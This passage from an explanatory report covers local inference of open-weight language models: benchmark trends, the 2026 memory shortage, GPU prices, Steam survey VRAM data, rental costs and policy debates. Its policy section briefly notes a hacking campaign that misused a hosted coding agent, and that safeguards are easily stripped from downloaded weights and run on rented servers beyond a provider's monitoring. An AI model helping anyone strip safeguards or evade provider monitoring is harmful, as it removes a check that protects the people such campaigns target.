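| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 47 | 26 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | January 2025 | 62 | 41 |
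| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | 59 | 48 |

DeepSeek and Alibaba built the two later models by training the Qwen2.5 design further. DeepSeek used distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model learned to produce worked solutions like those from DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1. Distillation takes less compute than training from scratch because the large model has already learned to solve the problems.

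Alibaba trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems whose answers a program could check, and training reinforced whatever led to correct answers. This taught it to write out long reasoning before answering, without adding any weights.

Reasoning before answering explains only part of the improvement. Gemma 3, from March 2025, scored 10 on the April 2026 version of the index. Gemma 4 31B, a year later, scored 32 without reasoning and 39 with it. So 22 of the 29 points gained came without reasoning, although reasoning training may also have improved the direct answers.

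Better training data probably accounts for much of the rest. *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1* describes how Alibaba trained Qwen3 in three stages on progressively longer and more complex text, then on long chains of reasoning, and used the unfinished models to generate further examples. Microsoft's 15-billion-parameter Phi 4, trained largely on synthetic text, scored 28 on the 2025 index. Google's Gemma 2 27B, six months older and nearly twice the size, scored 20.

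The same trend appears on larger machines. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* identifies the best open model that ran at a usable speed on a laptop with 128 GB of unified memory. The model for May 2024 scored 10, and the one for October 2025 scored 33.

### A forecast for the RTX 5090

At a conference in mid-2026, Ahmad Osman (2026) predicted in *The Desktop Frontier* that a future model on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 by late 2027. He called the forecast conservative, but he founded Osmantic, a company that helps people and businesses run their own models, so he has an interest in optimistic forecasts.

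He relied on the "densing law", which researchers reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* after testing 51 open models on five benchmarks. They found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved about every three and a half months. Shrinking from 750 billion parameters to the 40 billion that fit on an RTX 5090 takes 4.2 halvings, or about 15 months, which is consistent with the forecast. But the law describes a past trend, measured on older public benchmarks in models without reasoning or agent training. It may not hold for harder work, and factual recall in particular seems to depend on size.

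Osman's forecast has almost come true already on the index score. Qwen3.8 27B, which needs only a 24 GB card, came within a point of GLM-5.2 in August 2026. Osman didn't say what would count as a match. If a match must also cover factual knowledge and long agent tasks, nobody has yet shown that a single-card model achieves one.

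## 2026: the memory shortage and the price of a large card

The models at the top of the single-card ranking in December 2026 need a 24 GB card, and by then new cards with that much memory or more were scarce and expensive. In November 2025 the cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States cost about $2,500. A year later the cheapest one at Newegg, a large online shop, cost $6,599. Cards with less memory also became more expensive. Most of the increase was due to a shortage of memory chips that began in late 2025.

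### Where the memory went

System RAM, GDDR and HBM are all kinds of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make all three from the same silicon wafers, so a company that produces more HBM has fewer wafers for everything else.

HBM also needs about three times as many wafers per gigabyte as DDR5, the current type of system RAM, according to a figure Micron gave in 2024. Suppose a company makes 100 wafers of ordinary memory a month and switches 15 of them to HBM. Its output of ordinary memory falls by 15%, and the 15 HBM wafers hold only as much as 5 ordinary ones. Total output in gigabytes falls by 10%, even though the company makes the same number of wafers.

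Data centres also need a lot of ordinary DRAM for their servers. Their owners order in bulk, sign contracts far ahead and pay high prices, so memory makers tend to serve them first. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already found buyers for its entire 2026 output. Two months later, Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to free up supply for larger customers.

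The GDDR on graphics cards has to compete for what is left. PC Partner, which owns the card brands Zotac, Inno3D and Manli, sold fewer cards in the first half of 2026 because of shortages, while its average selling price rose 10.7% from a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse* (2026). Net profit more than doubled, from about 4% of revenue to 8.5%. So the price increases more than covered the company's higher costs, and buyers paid partly for scarcity.

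### How long it may last

Memory makers can't add supply quickly because a new factory takes years to build. In December 2025, Micron expected tight supply to continue beyond 2026 and planned to produce the first wafers at its new Idaho factory in mid-2027. Micron earns more while memory is scarce, so it has some incentive to forecast a long shortage, but its construction schedule supports the forecast. In August, PC Partner expected card prices to keep rising until the end of 2026, with the worst shortages among cheap cards.

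New graphics cards are unlikely to help before then. Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026) cites rumours that the next generation will not arrive until late 2027 or 2028, and attributes the delay mainly to costs, including the cost of memory. It also says some of the new cards may have less VRAM than the current ones.

### Prices in ten countries

The most systematic record of what buyers pay is a survey of ten countries that TechSpot repeats every few months. For each card in each country, its staff search price comparison sites for the cheapest model, check that a shop has it in stock, and record the price. They also convert the card's US launch price into local currency and add local taxes so that the two prices can be compared fairly.

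Prices rose over the winter and then mostly held steady. TechSpot (2026) found that the RTX 5070 Ti cost 25% more in February than in November 2025, with rises of nearly 40% in some countries. In July, TechSpot (2026) put the average card 16% above its launch price, or 10% excluding the RTX 5090. GeForce cards with 16 GB were roughly 20% above launch, while the 8 GB RTX 5060 sold for about its launch price. Canada had the highest prices relative to launch, and in Australia the average card was slightly below its launch price.

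The price of DDR5 had more than quadrupled over the same eight months. Card prices rose much less, partly because memory is only part of what a buyer pays for, and partly because shops were still selling cards bought months earlier. High prices had slowed sales, which made the old stock last longer. Retailers told TechSpot that a new 16 GB GeForce card already cost them 10% to 15% more than a few weeks before, and some card makers warned of rises of up to 40%.

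The increases reached shops in the autumn. *GPU prices are now 28% above MSRP on average* (Connor, 2026) reported that by the start of September, cards across ten countries averaged 28% above their launch prices. On 2 November, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported a rise of 35% in three months. On top of July's 16%, that puts the average card about 55% above its launch price.

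TechSpot records the cheapest offer, so most people pay more than the prices it reports, especially if they want a better cooler or a particular brand. Its figures are better for tracking price changes than price levels, though a single shop selling out can make the lowest price jump. In the United States, the RTX 5050, NVIDIA's cheapest current desktop card, went from $310 to $420 in one month, 68% above its launch price. Across all ten countries, it was 41% above launch.

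More increases may have followed. Leong (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, relayed supply-chain reports of price increases of about $500 for some versions of the RTX 5090 and $370 to $420 for the RTX 5080. The figures came from a Chinese source through a leaker, and NVIDIA had not announced them.

### What eight more gigabytes cost

The two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti differ almost only in memory, so the difference in their prices is roughly what buyers pay for the extra VRAM. The table uses NVIDIA's launch prices and TechSpot's US prices.

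| Date | 8 GB version | 16 GB version | Gap | Per extra GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, April 2025 | $379 | $429 | $50 | $6 |
| November 2025 | $340 | $400 | $60 | $8 |
| April 2026 | $390 | $500 | $110 | $14 |
| July 2026 | $360 | $570 | $210 | $26 |

Between April and July, the 8 GB card got cheaper in the United States while the 16 GB card got more expensive. The price gap between them also widened in Germany, from €80 in November to €190 in July.

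Chip costs probably explain only part of this. AMD also sells its RX 9060 XT with 8 or 16 GB, and the US price gap between the two versions grew only from $75 to $90 over the same months. AMD's card uses the older GDDR6, but TechSpot considers both companies equally exposed to rising GDDR costs. Stronger demand for NVIDIA's 16 GB cards, perhaps partly from people who run AI models, may account for some of the difference.

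### The RTX 5090's price by date

No other GeForce card's price rose more than the RTX 5090's. The card was already hard to find at its launch price of $1,999. TweakTown's *It's official, high-end gamers* describes prices of around $2,750 for much of 2025, then a dip towards $2,000 and a jump to $2,850. Germany had a similar dip, from over €3,000 just after launch to only slightly above NVIDIA's recommended price when heise online published *Falling Graphics card prices*. Five other GeForce cards were then selling below their recommended prices.

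| Date | US price | Multiple of launch price | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $1,999 | 1.0 | Launch price |
| September 2025 | $2,250 | 1.1 | Cheapest new card |
| November 2025 | $2,500 | 1.3 | Cheapest new card |
| April 2026 | $3,700 | 1.9 | Cheapest new card |
| July 2026 | $3,980 | 2.0 | Cheapest new card |
| August 2026 | $4,288 | 2.1 | Cheapest new card |
| 1 September 2026 | $4,999 | 2.5 | Cheapest new card |
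| 14 September 2026 | $6,395 | 3.2 | Amazon reseller |
| 17 October 2026 | $8,500 | 4.3 | Amazon listing |
| 15 November 2026 | $6,599 | 3.3 | Cheapest at Newegg |

The November 2025, April and July prices come from TechSpot, and the August price comes from Tom's Hardware's list. The September 2025 and September 2026 prices for a new card come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. The $4,999 card, a Zotac at Newegg, came with a power supply and a game worth about $200 together. The cheapest card in Germany cost €4,850 on the same day, €800 more than a month earlier. Ten days later it cost over €5,200, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026).

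Then US online shops ran out of the RTX 5090. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reported on 14 September that only resellers on Newegg and Amazon still offered the card, mostly for $6,500 to $9,500. Some sellers had poor ratings, and recent customers of one complained that their orders never arrived. The September and October prices in the table are therefore asking prices, and they give little indication of how many people paid them.

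That month, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reported that large numbers of RTX 5090s were going into AI servers instead of gaming PCs. NVIDIA's driver licence restricts this, but a company that can't get a data-centre GPU may still find a $5,000 card attractive.

### The reported halt in production

In October a leaker posted what they described as a factory notice. According to the notice, NVIDIA would stop making the RTX 5090, including the versions for China, and a 24 GB RTX 5080 would replace the 16 GB one and become the top GeForce card. A second leaker agreed and added that NVIDIA would use the GB202 chip only for professional and data-centre cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* called the claim unverified.

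Two Taiwanese websites quoted Jeff Fisher, a senior vice president at NVIDIA, as saying in an interview after an event that the company had not discontinued the RTX 5090 and was still shipping it in limited numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* noted that NVIDIA had not answered the site's questions. The card was missing from NVIDIA's store at the time.

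The RTX 5090 came back into stock at Newegg in mid-November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* counted 11 models that Newegg sold and shipped itself. This fits Fisher's account better than the leak, but the cards could have come from chips that NVIDIA delivered before any halt. NVIDIA does have a commercial motive for a halt, since a scarce GB202 chip earns it more in an RTX PRO 6000, which sells for several times the RTX 5090's launch price.

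Prices had started to fall by 30 November, when Schilling described the decline in *GeForce RTX 5090* on the German site Hardwareluxx. By 5 December they had dropped almost 15% in a month, according to *GeForce RTX 5090 подешевела почти на 15% за месяц* on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru. If the cheapest card at Newegg fell by the same percentage, it would now cost about $5,600, still 2.8 times the launch price.

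### Dollars per gigabyte

The price per gigabyte of memory shows how this year compares with earlier ones. This table gives it for the GeForce cards in the capacity table above, at their launch prices.

| GeForce series | 60 class | 70 class | 80 class | Flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2016) | $42 | $47 | $75 | $100 |
| 20 (2018) | $58 | $62 | $87 | $91 |
| 30 (2020) | $27 | $62 | $70 | $62 |
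| 40 (2022) | $37 | $50 | $75 | $67 |
| 50 (2025) | $37 | $46 | $62 | $62 |

The GTX 1070 cost $379 for 8 GB, and nine years later the RTX 5070 cost $549 for 12 GB, nearly the same price per gigabyte. US consumer prices rose by about a third over that period, so a gigabyte in the 70 class became about a quarter cheaper in real terms. The price per gigabyte fell further for flagships, with almost all of the drop coming by 2020. The RTX 3060 had the lowest price per gigabyte.

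Shop prices moved the other way in 2026. The next table compares launch prices with the lowest US prices that Tom's Hardware listed in August.

| Card | Memory | Per GB at launch | Per GB in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RX 9060 XT 16 GB | 16 GB | $22 | $28 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16 GB | 16 GB | $27 | $36 |
| RX 9070 XT | 16 GB | $37 | $45 |
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $37 | $42 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $46 | $52 |
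| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $47 | $59 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $62 | $79 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $62 | $134 |

At launch, the RTX 5090 and the RTX 5080 cost the same per gigabyte of memory. By August the 5090 cost 70% more per gigabyte than the 5080, and at Newegg's November price it cost $206 per gigabyte. Someone who only wanted 32 GB could pay less for a workstation card. In July TechSpot found the RTX PRO 4500, which has 32 GB and a GPU comparable to the RTX 5080's, for about $3,100, or $97 per gigabyte.

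Most of the autumn price increase for mid-range cards came after August. If the RTX 5070 rose 35%, the survey's average, from its July price of $600, it cost about $810 in October, or $68 per gigabyte. The GTX 1070 cost $47 per gigabyte in 2016, or about $64 in today's money, so a rise of that size would have cancelled all of the past decade's improvement in inflation-adjusted price per gigabyte.

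The launch price per gigabyte in the 70 class fell in each of the two generations before the shortage, but the trend reversed in 2026. The reversal may not be permanent. Cryptocurrency miners drove cards to about twice their launch prices in 2021, and prices came back down in 2022 when mining collapsed. A similar fall this time would require either more memory factories or weaker demand from data centres.

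### The RTX 50 Super cards and the 24 GB RTX 5080

NVIDIA usually refreshes a series midway through its life with "Super" versions. For the RTX 50 series, the simplest upgrade would be replacing the 2 GB memory chips with 3 GB ones. With the same GPU and number of memory chips, a 192-bit card like the RTX 5070 would go from 12 to 18 GB, and a 256-bit card like the RTX 5080 from 16 to 24 GB. In July, Morales reported that these cards were ready but that NVIDIA was holding them back because their retail price would be far above its target.

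A 3 GB memory chip reportedly costs two to three times as much as a 2 GB chip. Replacing the eight 2 GB chips on an RTX 5080 with eight 3 GB chips would increase its memory by 50%, from 16 GB to 24 GB, but NVIDIA would pay two to three times as much for the chips.

On the same figures, sixteen 2 GB chips mounted on both sides of the board would be a better deal, because they would cost 16 units and hold 32 GB. The RTX PRO 4500 already has 32 GB on a 256-bit bus. But a GeForce version would need a more complicated board and would compete directly with that workstation card, reviving the old dispute over whether NVIDIA protects its professional line.

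Workstation cards also compete for the 3 GB chips. One RTX PRO 6000 uses 32 of them, enough for four 24 GB RTX 5080s, and its buyers can afford to pay more for memory.

A 24 GB RTX 5080 is the only card from this refresh with several reports pointing to a release soon. The October leak listed it as the new top of the GeForce range, and Lilly expected it right after Christmas, but NVIDIA has not announced it. At the 16 GB version's August price per gigabyte, it would cost about $1,900, close to the launch price of the 32 GB RTX 5090. If the leak is right about both cards, the most memory on a GeForce card still in production would fall from 32 GB to 24 GB.

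### What AMD and Intel offer

AMD has three current gaming cards with 16 GB: the RX 9060 XT 16 GB, the RX 9070 and the RX 9070 XT. For most of 2026 they were the cheapest new cards with that much memory. In July, on average across TechSpot's ten countries, the RX 9060 XT cost 22% less than the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, and the RTX 5070 Ti cost 42% more than the RX 9070 XT. The two RX 9070 cards were only 4% and 8% above their launch prices. The lower prices come with a disadvantage for running AI models, since many programs support NVIDIA's cards first and best.

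AMD's prices have since begun to catch up. The company confirmed over the summer that it would raise them in the second half of the year, and TechSpot found Radeon prices rising faster than GeForce prices in the autumn. The RX 9060 XT 16 GB rose 22.7% in the month to early December, according to PlayGround.ru, while the RTX 5090 got cheaper. AMD also launched the RX 9070 GRE in the spring at $550, the same launch price as the RX 9070. The GRE is 17% slower and has 12 GB of memory instead of 16 GB.

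The Arc B580 has the most memory of Intel's current gaming cards, at 12 GB. Shops stocked fewer models of the card in July than in April, and it cost 17% more than at launch. Intel buyers who want 16 GB or more need the older Arc A770 or a workstation card such as the Arc Pro B60.

Buyers who wanted 24 GB from AMD had to look for the RX 7900 XTX from 2022, and many apparently did. *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay* (Murtaza, 2026) covers six weeks of price tracking up to September. Prices rose more for used graphics cards than for any other second-hand hardware tracked, and the RX 7900 XTX and the RTX 5080 each rose 27%.

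## End of 2026: who can run capable open models at home

High card prices matter most to people who haven't bought a card yet. The best public record of what people already own is the hardware survey on Steam, the largest PC game store. Each month, Valve, which runs Steam, asks a sample of users whether it may record their computers' specifications. HotHardware's *Steam's New Hardware Survey Shows Big Changes* notes that the sample is supposedly random, participation is optional, and Valve doesn't explain the method in detail.

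### Video memory on Steam

Valve (2026) recorded these amounts of video memory in September 2026:

| Video memory | Share of machines |
|---|---|
| Under 8 GB | 19.2% |
| 8 to 11 GB | 29.5% |
| 12 GB | 13.1% |
| 16 to 22 GB | 29.6% |
| 24 GB | 5.5% |
| 32 or 64 GB | 1.9% |
| Other | 1.3% |

The most common size was 16 GB, at 27.2%, just ahead of 8 GB at 26.7%. It had overtaken 8 GB in July, with 25.9% against 25.3%. At face value, half of all machines in September had at least 12 GB, 37% had at least 16 GB and 7.4% had at least 24 GB.

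Those numbers are hard to reconcile with what people were buying. TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular graphics* (2026) puts the share with 16 GB at only 6.8% in August 2025. That share would have had to nearly quadruple in eleven months, during a memory shortage that hit 16 GB cards harder than 8 GB ones.

### How much of the jump is real

| Month | Share with 16 GB |
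|---|---|
| August 2025 | 6.8% |
| December 2025 | 8.7% |
| January 2026 | 14.6% |
| April 2026 | 23.5% |
| May 2026 | 24.1% |
| July 2026 | 25.9% |
| September 2026 | 27.2% |

Most of the rise came between December and April. In January alone, Valve recorded a gain of 5.85 percentage points for 16 GB and a loss of 4.01 points for 12 GB. But the 12 GB cards that the survey lists by name, such as the RTX 3060 and RTX 5070, together gained about half a point that month, so the measurement must have changed.

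Valve admitted soon afterwards that Steam had reported some cards' VRAM wrongly. According to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings* (2026), Valve listed a fix in the notes for a test version of Steam. It also said that on computers with more than one graphics processor, Steam would now report the one with the most VRAM. Valve didn't say how many machines were affected. Notebookcheck (2026) expected the error to remain in the February results because only test users had the fix.

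TechRadar attributes some of the growth to another correction, since Steam had been grouping some 16 GB Radeon cards into a generic category. That correction appears in May, when Valve first listed the RX 9070 XT by name, at 1.24% of machines. The share of machines with 16 GB rose by only 0.54 points that month, so listing the cards by name had little effect on the memory figures.

From May to September the 16 GB share rose by about 0.8 points a month, which is a more believable rate for purchases, though that period also has problems.

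### Memory that isn't on a card

HotHardware suspects that the 16 GB figure includes a lot of integrated graphics, which are GPUs built into the main processor that use system RAM. Valve's September table supports this. It lists 0.5% of machines with 64 GB, which no consumer graphics card has. Another 1.0% have 22 GB. The only GeForce cards with 22 GB are RTX 2080 Ti cards that workshops have rebuilt, but all RTX 2080 Ti cards together make up only 0.2%.

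The 12 GB row, at 13.06% of machines, doesn't add up either. The RTX 5070, 3060, 4070 and 4070 Super alone account for 13.08%, and seven other models on the list that normally have 12 GB account for another 2.85%. Some 12 GB cards must therefore appear under a different size.

The rule about multiple graphics processors may be the reason. Windows usually lets integrated graphics use up to half of system RAM, which is 16 GB on a PC with 32 GB. If Steam counts that memory, a PC with a 12 GB card and integrated graphics would be listed as having 16 GB of video memory.

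Counting the cards by name avoids the problem. Ten models in the September list have only ever come with 16 GB, and they account for 8.1% of machines. Three more, the RTX 5060 Ti, RTX 4060 Ti and RX 9060 XT, come with 8 or 16 GB, and the survey doesn't separate the versions. They add at most 7.3 points, so between 8% and 15% of machines have a listed card with 16 GB, compared with 27% in the memory table. Valve groups rarer cards as "Other", which makes up another 8.8%. Even if all of those had 16 GB, the total would be 24%.

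The difference between the card list and the memory table is larger for cards with the most memory. The listed 24 GB cards (the RTX 4090, RTX 3090 and RX 7900 XTX) add up to 1.4%, while the memory table shows 5.5% at 24 GB. The RTX 5090, which has 32 GB, is at 0.38%, while the table shows 1.4% of machines at 32 GB.

### A noisy sample

The mix of people who answer the survey also changes from month to month. Club386's *Valve's latest Steam Hardware Survey is massively out of whack* (2026) reports that in February the share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese rose by 30.74 points, while English fell by 14.74. A similar but smaller swing, of 7.42 points, happened in September. The RTX 5070 rose by 2.3 points that month, to 5.86% of machines.

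Schroth's *November Steam Survey* (2026) put the RTX 5070 back at 3.78% in October, tied with the RTX 3060. The one-third drop in four weeks does not mean that a third of owners stopped using the card. Tom's Hardware's *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops* reported that the share of PCs with 32 GB of system RAM also rose by almost 5 points in September and then fell by more than 5% in October. With swings this large, a change of a point or two in one month means very little.

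In November the RTX 5070 moved narrowly ahead of the RTX 3060, and Schroth thinks the lead is real. The RTX 3060 is more than five years old and is popular partly because NVIDIA put the 12 GB version back on sale this year, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). So the two most common cards on Steam both have 12 GB of video memory.

### Who isn't in the survey

Steam's survey only includes computers with Steam installed. Their owners mostly play PC games and are more likely than average to own a graphics card, so the share of all home computers that could run a given model is lower than the share in the survey.

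The survey also misses people with high-memory machines. Someone who has built a computer with three used RTX 3090s to run language models may have no reason to install a games store on it. Macs, whose unified memory suits large models, make up only 1.9% of the sample.

Phones can't run capable open models. Sood and Savelka list 8 GB of memory for the iPhone 17, 12 GB for the iPhone 17 Pro and 16 GB for Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which is as much as an RTX 5080 has. But phones share that memory with everything else they are doing, and they read it far more slowly than a graphics card does.

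The survey gives only percentages, but Valve reported 132 million monthly users for 2021. With that many users, the 1.8% of machines with a listed card of 24 GB or more would be about 2.3 million computers.

### Matching machines to models

The next table combines the September figures with the size of model that fits. It assumes 4.89 bits per weight (the Q4_K_M format), 2 GiB of working space, and 1 to 2 GB for the text. The middle columns give the share from Valve's memory table and the share that the named cards support. Where the second share is a range, the low end assumes that all cards sold in both 8 GB and 16 GB versions have 8 GB, and the high end assumes they all have 16 GB.

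| Memory | Valve's memory table | Named cards | Largest dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB or more | 80% | about 65% | 8 billion |
| 12 GB or more | 50% | 26% to 33% | 15 billion |
| 16 GB or more | 37% | 10% to 17% | 22 billion |
| 24 GB or more | 7.4% | 1.8% | 35 billion |
| 32 GB or more | 1.9% | 0.4% | 49 billion |

The top models in the single-card ranking have 26 to 35 billion parameters and need 24 GB of video memory, so only about one machine in fifty can hold them entirely on a listed card. Most machines can hold a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best model of that size, K2 Horizon 7B, scored 256, compared with 300 for the top models.

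That count is pessimistic, because a mixture-of-experts model doesn't have to fit entirely on the card. Qwen4 35B A3B reads only about 1.8 GB per token, so a PC with an 8 GB card and 32 GB of system RAM can keep the experts in RAM and still write up to about 40 tokens per second. The share of machines with at least 32 GB of system RAM rose from 44% in May to 49% in September. Valve doesn't publish combinations of RAM and graphics card, so the share that also has a suitable card is unknown, but it must be many times more than 1.8%.

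Running gpt-oss-120b, a 117-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that takes 65 GB, requires at least 64 GB of system RAM and a graphics card to hold the rest. About 4% of computers on Steam had that much RAM in September, so more of them could run the model, though slowly, than had a 24 GB card.

These larger shares depend on developers continuing to publish small mixture-of-experts models. A dense model with 27 billion parameters, such as Qwen3.8 27B, still needs a 24 GB card to answer at a reasonable speed.

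### The largest open models

The strongest open-weight models are too large for any of these machines. This table lists some of the leading ones since 2022, with their size at exactly 4 bits per weight. The last column shows how many of the top GeForce cards of the time (24 GB until 2025, 32 GB since) would be needed to hold the weights alone.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | Top cards needed |
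|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | 88 GB | 4 |
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 33 GB | 2 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 35 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 203 GB | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 14 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | about 1 trillion | 500 GB | 16 |
| GLM-5.2 | mid-2026 | about 750 billion | 375 GB | 12 |
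| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 16 |

In 2023, an enthusiast with two RTX 3090s could run the best open model. By 2025, the best open models were about fourteen times as large, but the top consumer card had a third more memory.

Mixtures of experts are a large part of the reason. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so a computer has to read all of its weights, about 203 GB at 4 bits, for every token. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them, or 16 GB, for each token. It needs more than twice the storage of Llama 3.1 405B but a small fraction of the reading and arithmetic. This design suits a company whose servers have plenty of memory and thousands of users, but it is a bad fit for somebody with a single card.

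Sixteen RTX 5090s would cost around $90,000 at the estimated early December price of about $5,600 each, not including the rest of the computer. They would draw 9,200 watts at their rated power, more than several ordinary household circuits can supply. Mistral Large 4 in the Q4_K_M format would take about 610 GB and need twenty cards by the same count.

Unified memory lowers the price, but not far enough. The 512 GB Mac Studio of 2025 could just hold 500 GB of weights, with almost no memory left for context or the operating system. The *Local Hardware and Model Bounds Database* puts the next big step in memory above $75,000, in NVIDIA's DGX Station class of machines, which it describes as local physically but not economically.

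### Renting the same models

People can use a large open-weight model without owning the memory to run it. Anyone may download the model, so hosting companies run the same files on data-centre GPUs and charge per token. A person with a ten-year-old laptop can use a model that would not fit in the combined memory of sixteen gaming cards.

For ordinary chatting this is very cheap. Take someone who asks 50 questions a day, each with 2,000 tokens of text to read and an answer of 500 tokens. Over a year the model reads 36.5 million tokens and writes 9.1 million. In late 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens read and $0.42 per million written for its V3.2, a model of roughly 670 billion parameters:

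36.5 × $0.28 + 9.1 × $0.42 = about $14 a year.

A 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti cost $570 in the United States in July 2026, the same as 40 years of that use at hosted prices, and it holds a far weaker model than the hosted one. If hosted prices were ten times higher, the card would still take four years to pay for itself.

Electricity alone can cost more than a hosted service. An RTX 5090 that writes 50 tokens per second needs 5.6 hours to write a million tokens. At its rated 575 watts, that takes 3.2 kilowatt-hours, or about $0.57 at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, while DeepSeek charged $0.42 for the same number of tokens. The card may draw less than its rating while it waits for memory, but the rest of the PC also uses power. A hosting company spends less per token because it processes many users' conversations at once.

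The other way to rent is by the hour, with a whole GPU and whatever model the customer wants to load on it. The point at which buying becomes cheaper is

hours = card price ÷ (hourly rent − hourly cost of electricity).

RTX 5090s rented for up to about $0.90 an hour on online marketplaces in 2025. At that rate, somebody who buys a card for $5,600 and spends $0.10 an hour on electricity breaks even after 7,000 hours, which is more than six years at three hours a day. Rents have probably gone up along with card prices, but even at double the rent, breaking even would still take three years. Owning pays off for people who keep a card busy all the time, since somebody who runs agents day and night would break even in under ten months and could sell the card afterwards.

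The difference is greater for the largest models. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, enough to run Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits with room for long texts. Renting them costs around $20 an hour at $2.50 per GPU-hour, a typical price in 2025. The $90,000 for sixteen gaming cards would pay for about 4,500 hours.

VRAM limits which models people can run themselves much more than which models they can use. The claim that it shuts people out is strongest for those who can't use a hosted service because they lack a reliable connection, have no way to pay, or aren't allowed to send their data to one.

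### What only a local model gives

Running a model at home has advantages that don't show up in a price comparison, though renting provides some of them as well.

Privacy is the clearest reason to run a model at home. Text that never leaves the house can't leak from a company's servers, and no court can order the company to keep it. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted for months and covered people who had nothing to do with the case. A rented GPU is more private than a chat service because the customer controls the software, but the machine still belongs to someone else. Clinics like those in the study of Gemma 2 27B on ordinary office hardware may prefer running a model at two tokens per second on their own machines to running it at fifty on someone else's.

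Only a local model works offline. This matters on a ship or at a remote site, and for anyone whose work can't stop when a provider has an outage.

Having a model's weights is what lets a customer modify it, so fine-tuning works just as well on a rented GPU as at home. Small models that fit on almost any device gain the most from fine-tuning. Sood and Savelka tested Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, whose weights take 3.4 GB at 16 bits, on HellaSwag, a test that asks which of four endings best continues a description. Without any training for the task, it got 59% right. After fine-tuning with LoRA, and with a small scoring component in place of the part that normally writes text, it got 91%, better than the published results of GPT-3, which is about a hundred times as large. HellaSwag is a narrow task with a fixed set of answers. A fine-tuned model of that size can sort messages on a phone, but it won't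 write a good report.

The last advantage is that nobody can take the model away. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, brought it back within days for paying users after many of them protested, and retired it from the service in February 2026. Users had no copy of their own to run. If a company stops hosting an open-weight model, another can host it, so people get most of this protection without a big card at home. But hosts drop old models when few customers use them, and a downloaded copy stays on the user's disk.

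### What policy writers make of it

The properties that users like in open models also worry governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says open-weight models have benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources. It also warns that developers can't recall the models after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that misuse is harder to prevent or trace outside a monitored service.

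Monitoring catches some misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a hacking campaign that used its coding agent and had banned the accounts involved. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. No provider could have monitored or banned the hackers if they had run an open model on their own computers. They could have switched to a weaker open model after the ban.

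The United States government has mostly emphasised the benefits of open models. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for encouraging them, partly because many companies and public bodies have sensitive data that they can't send to the vendor of a closed model. The plan also recommends improving the market for rented computing power so that startups and academics can get it, which fits the cost comparison better than subsidies for buying cards would.

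The European Union's AI Act takes a middle position. It exempts makers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold measures the computation used to train a model, not who can run it. A small model trained on a large one's answers can fall well below the threshold and still be quite capable, and this is the kind of model that fits on a home card. The EU can also designate models below the threshold, but it has to identify them first.

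The Steam figures are a poor guide to how much memory limits slow the spread of dangerous abilities, because they measure how many people can run a model, and serious misuse may need only one person. A group that wants a large model without its safeguards can download the weights and rent a server for an evening instead of owning sixteen cards. Memory limits mostly hold back people who can't rent a server or don't know how, and these are more often casual users than determined ones.

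Video memory limits don't hold home users back for long. The best model that fits on one consumer graphics card has trailed the frontier by five to sixteen months, depending on the measure, so a policy that relies on home computers being too small to run a capable model would stop working after about that long.

One good argument that the limits still help is about volume. A single card generating 50 tokens per second can run an agent or two, but a campaign against thousands of targets needs much more computing power, and the people selling it might notice. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Such a rule would cover people who rent large servers, but not people who run models on their own cards, and customers could switch to hosts in other countries.

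The other argument is that a delay of several months lets defenders use the stronger model first to find and fix the weaknesses that attackers will look for later, though this helps only if defenders use it.

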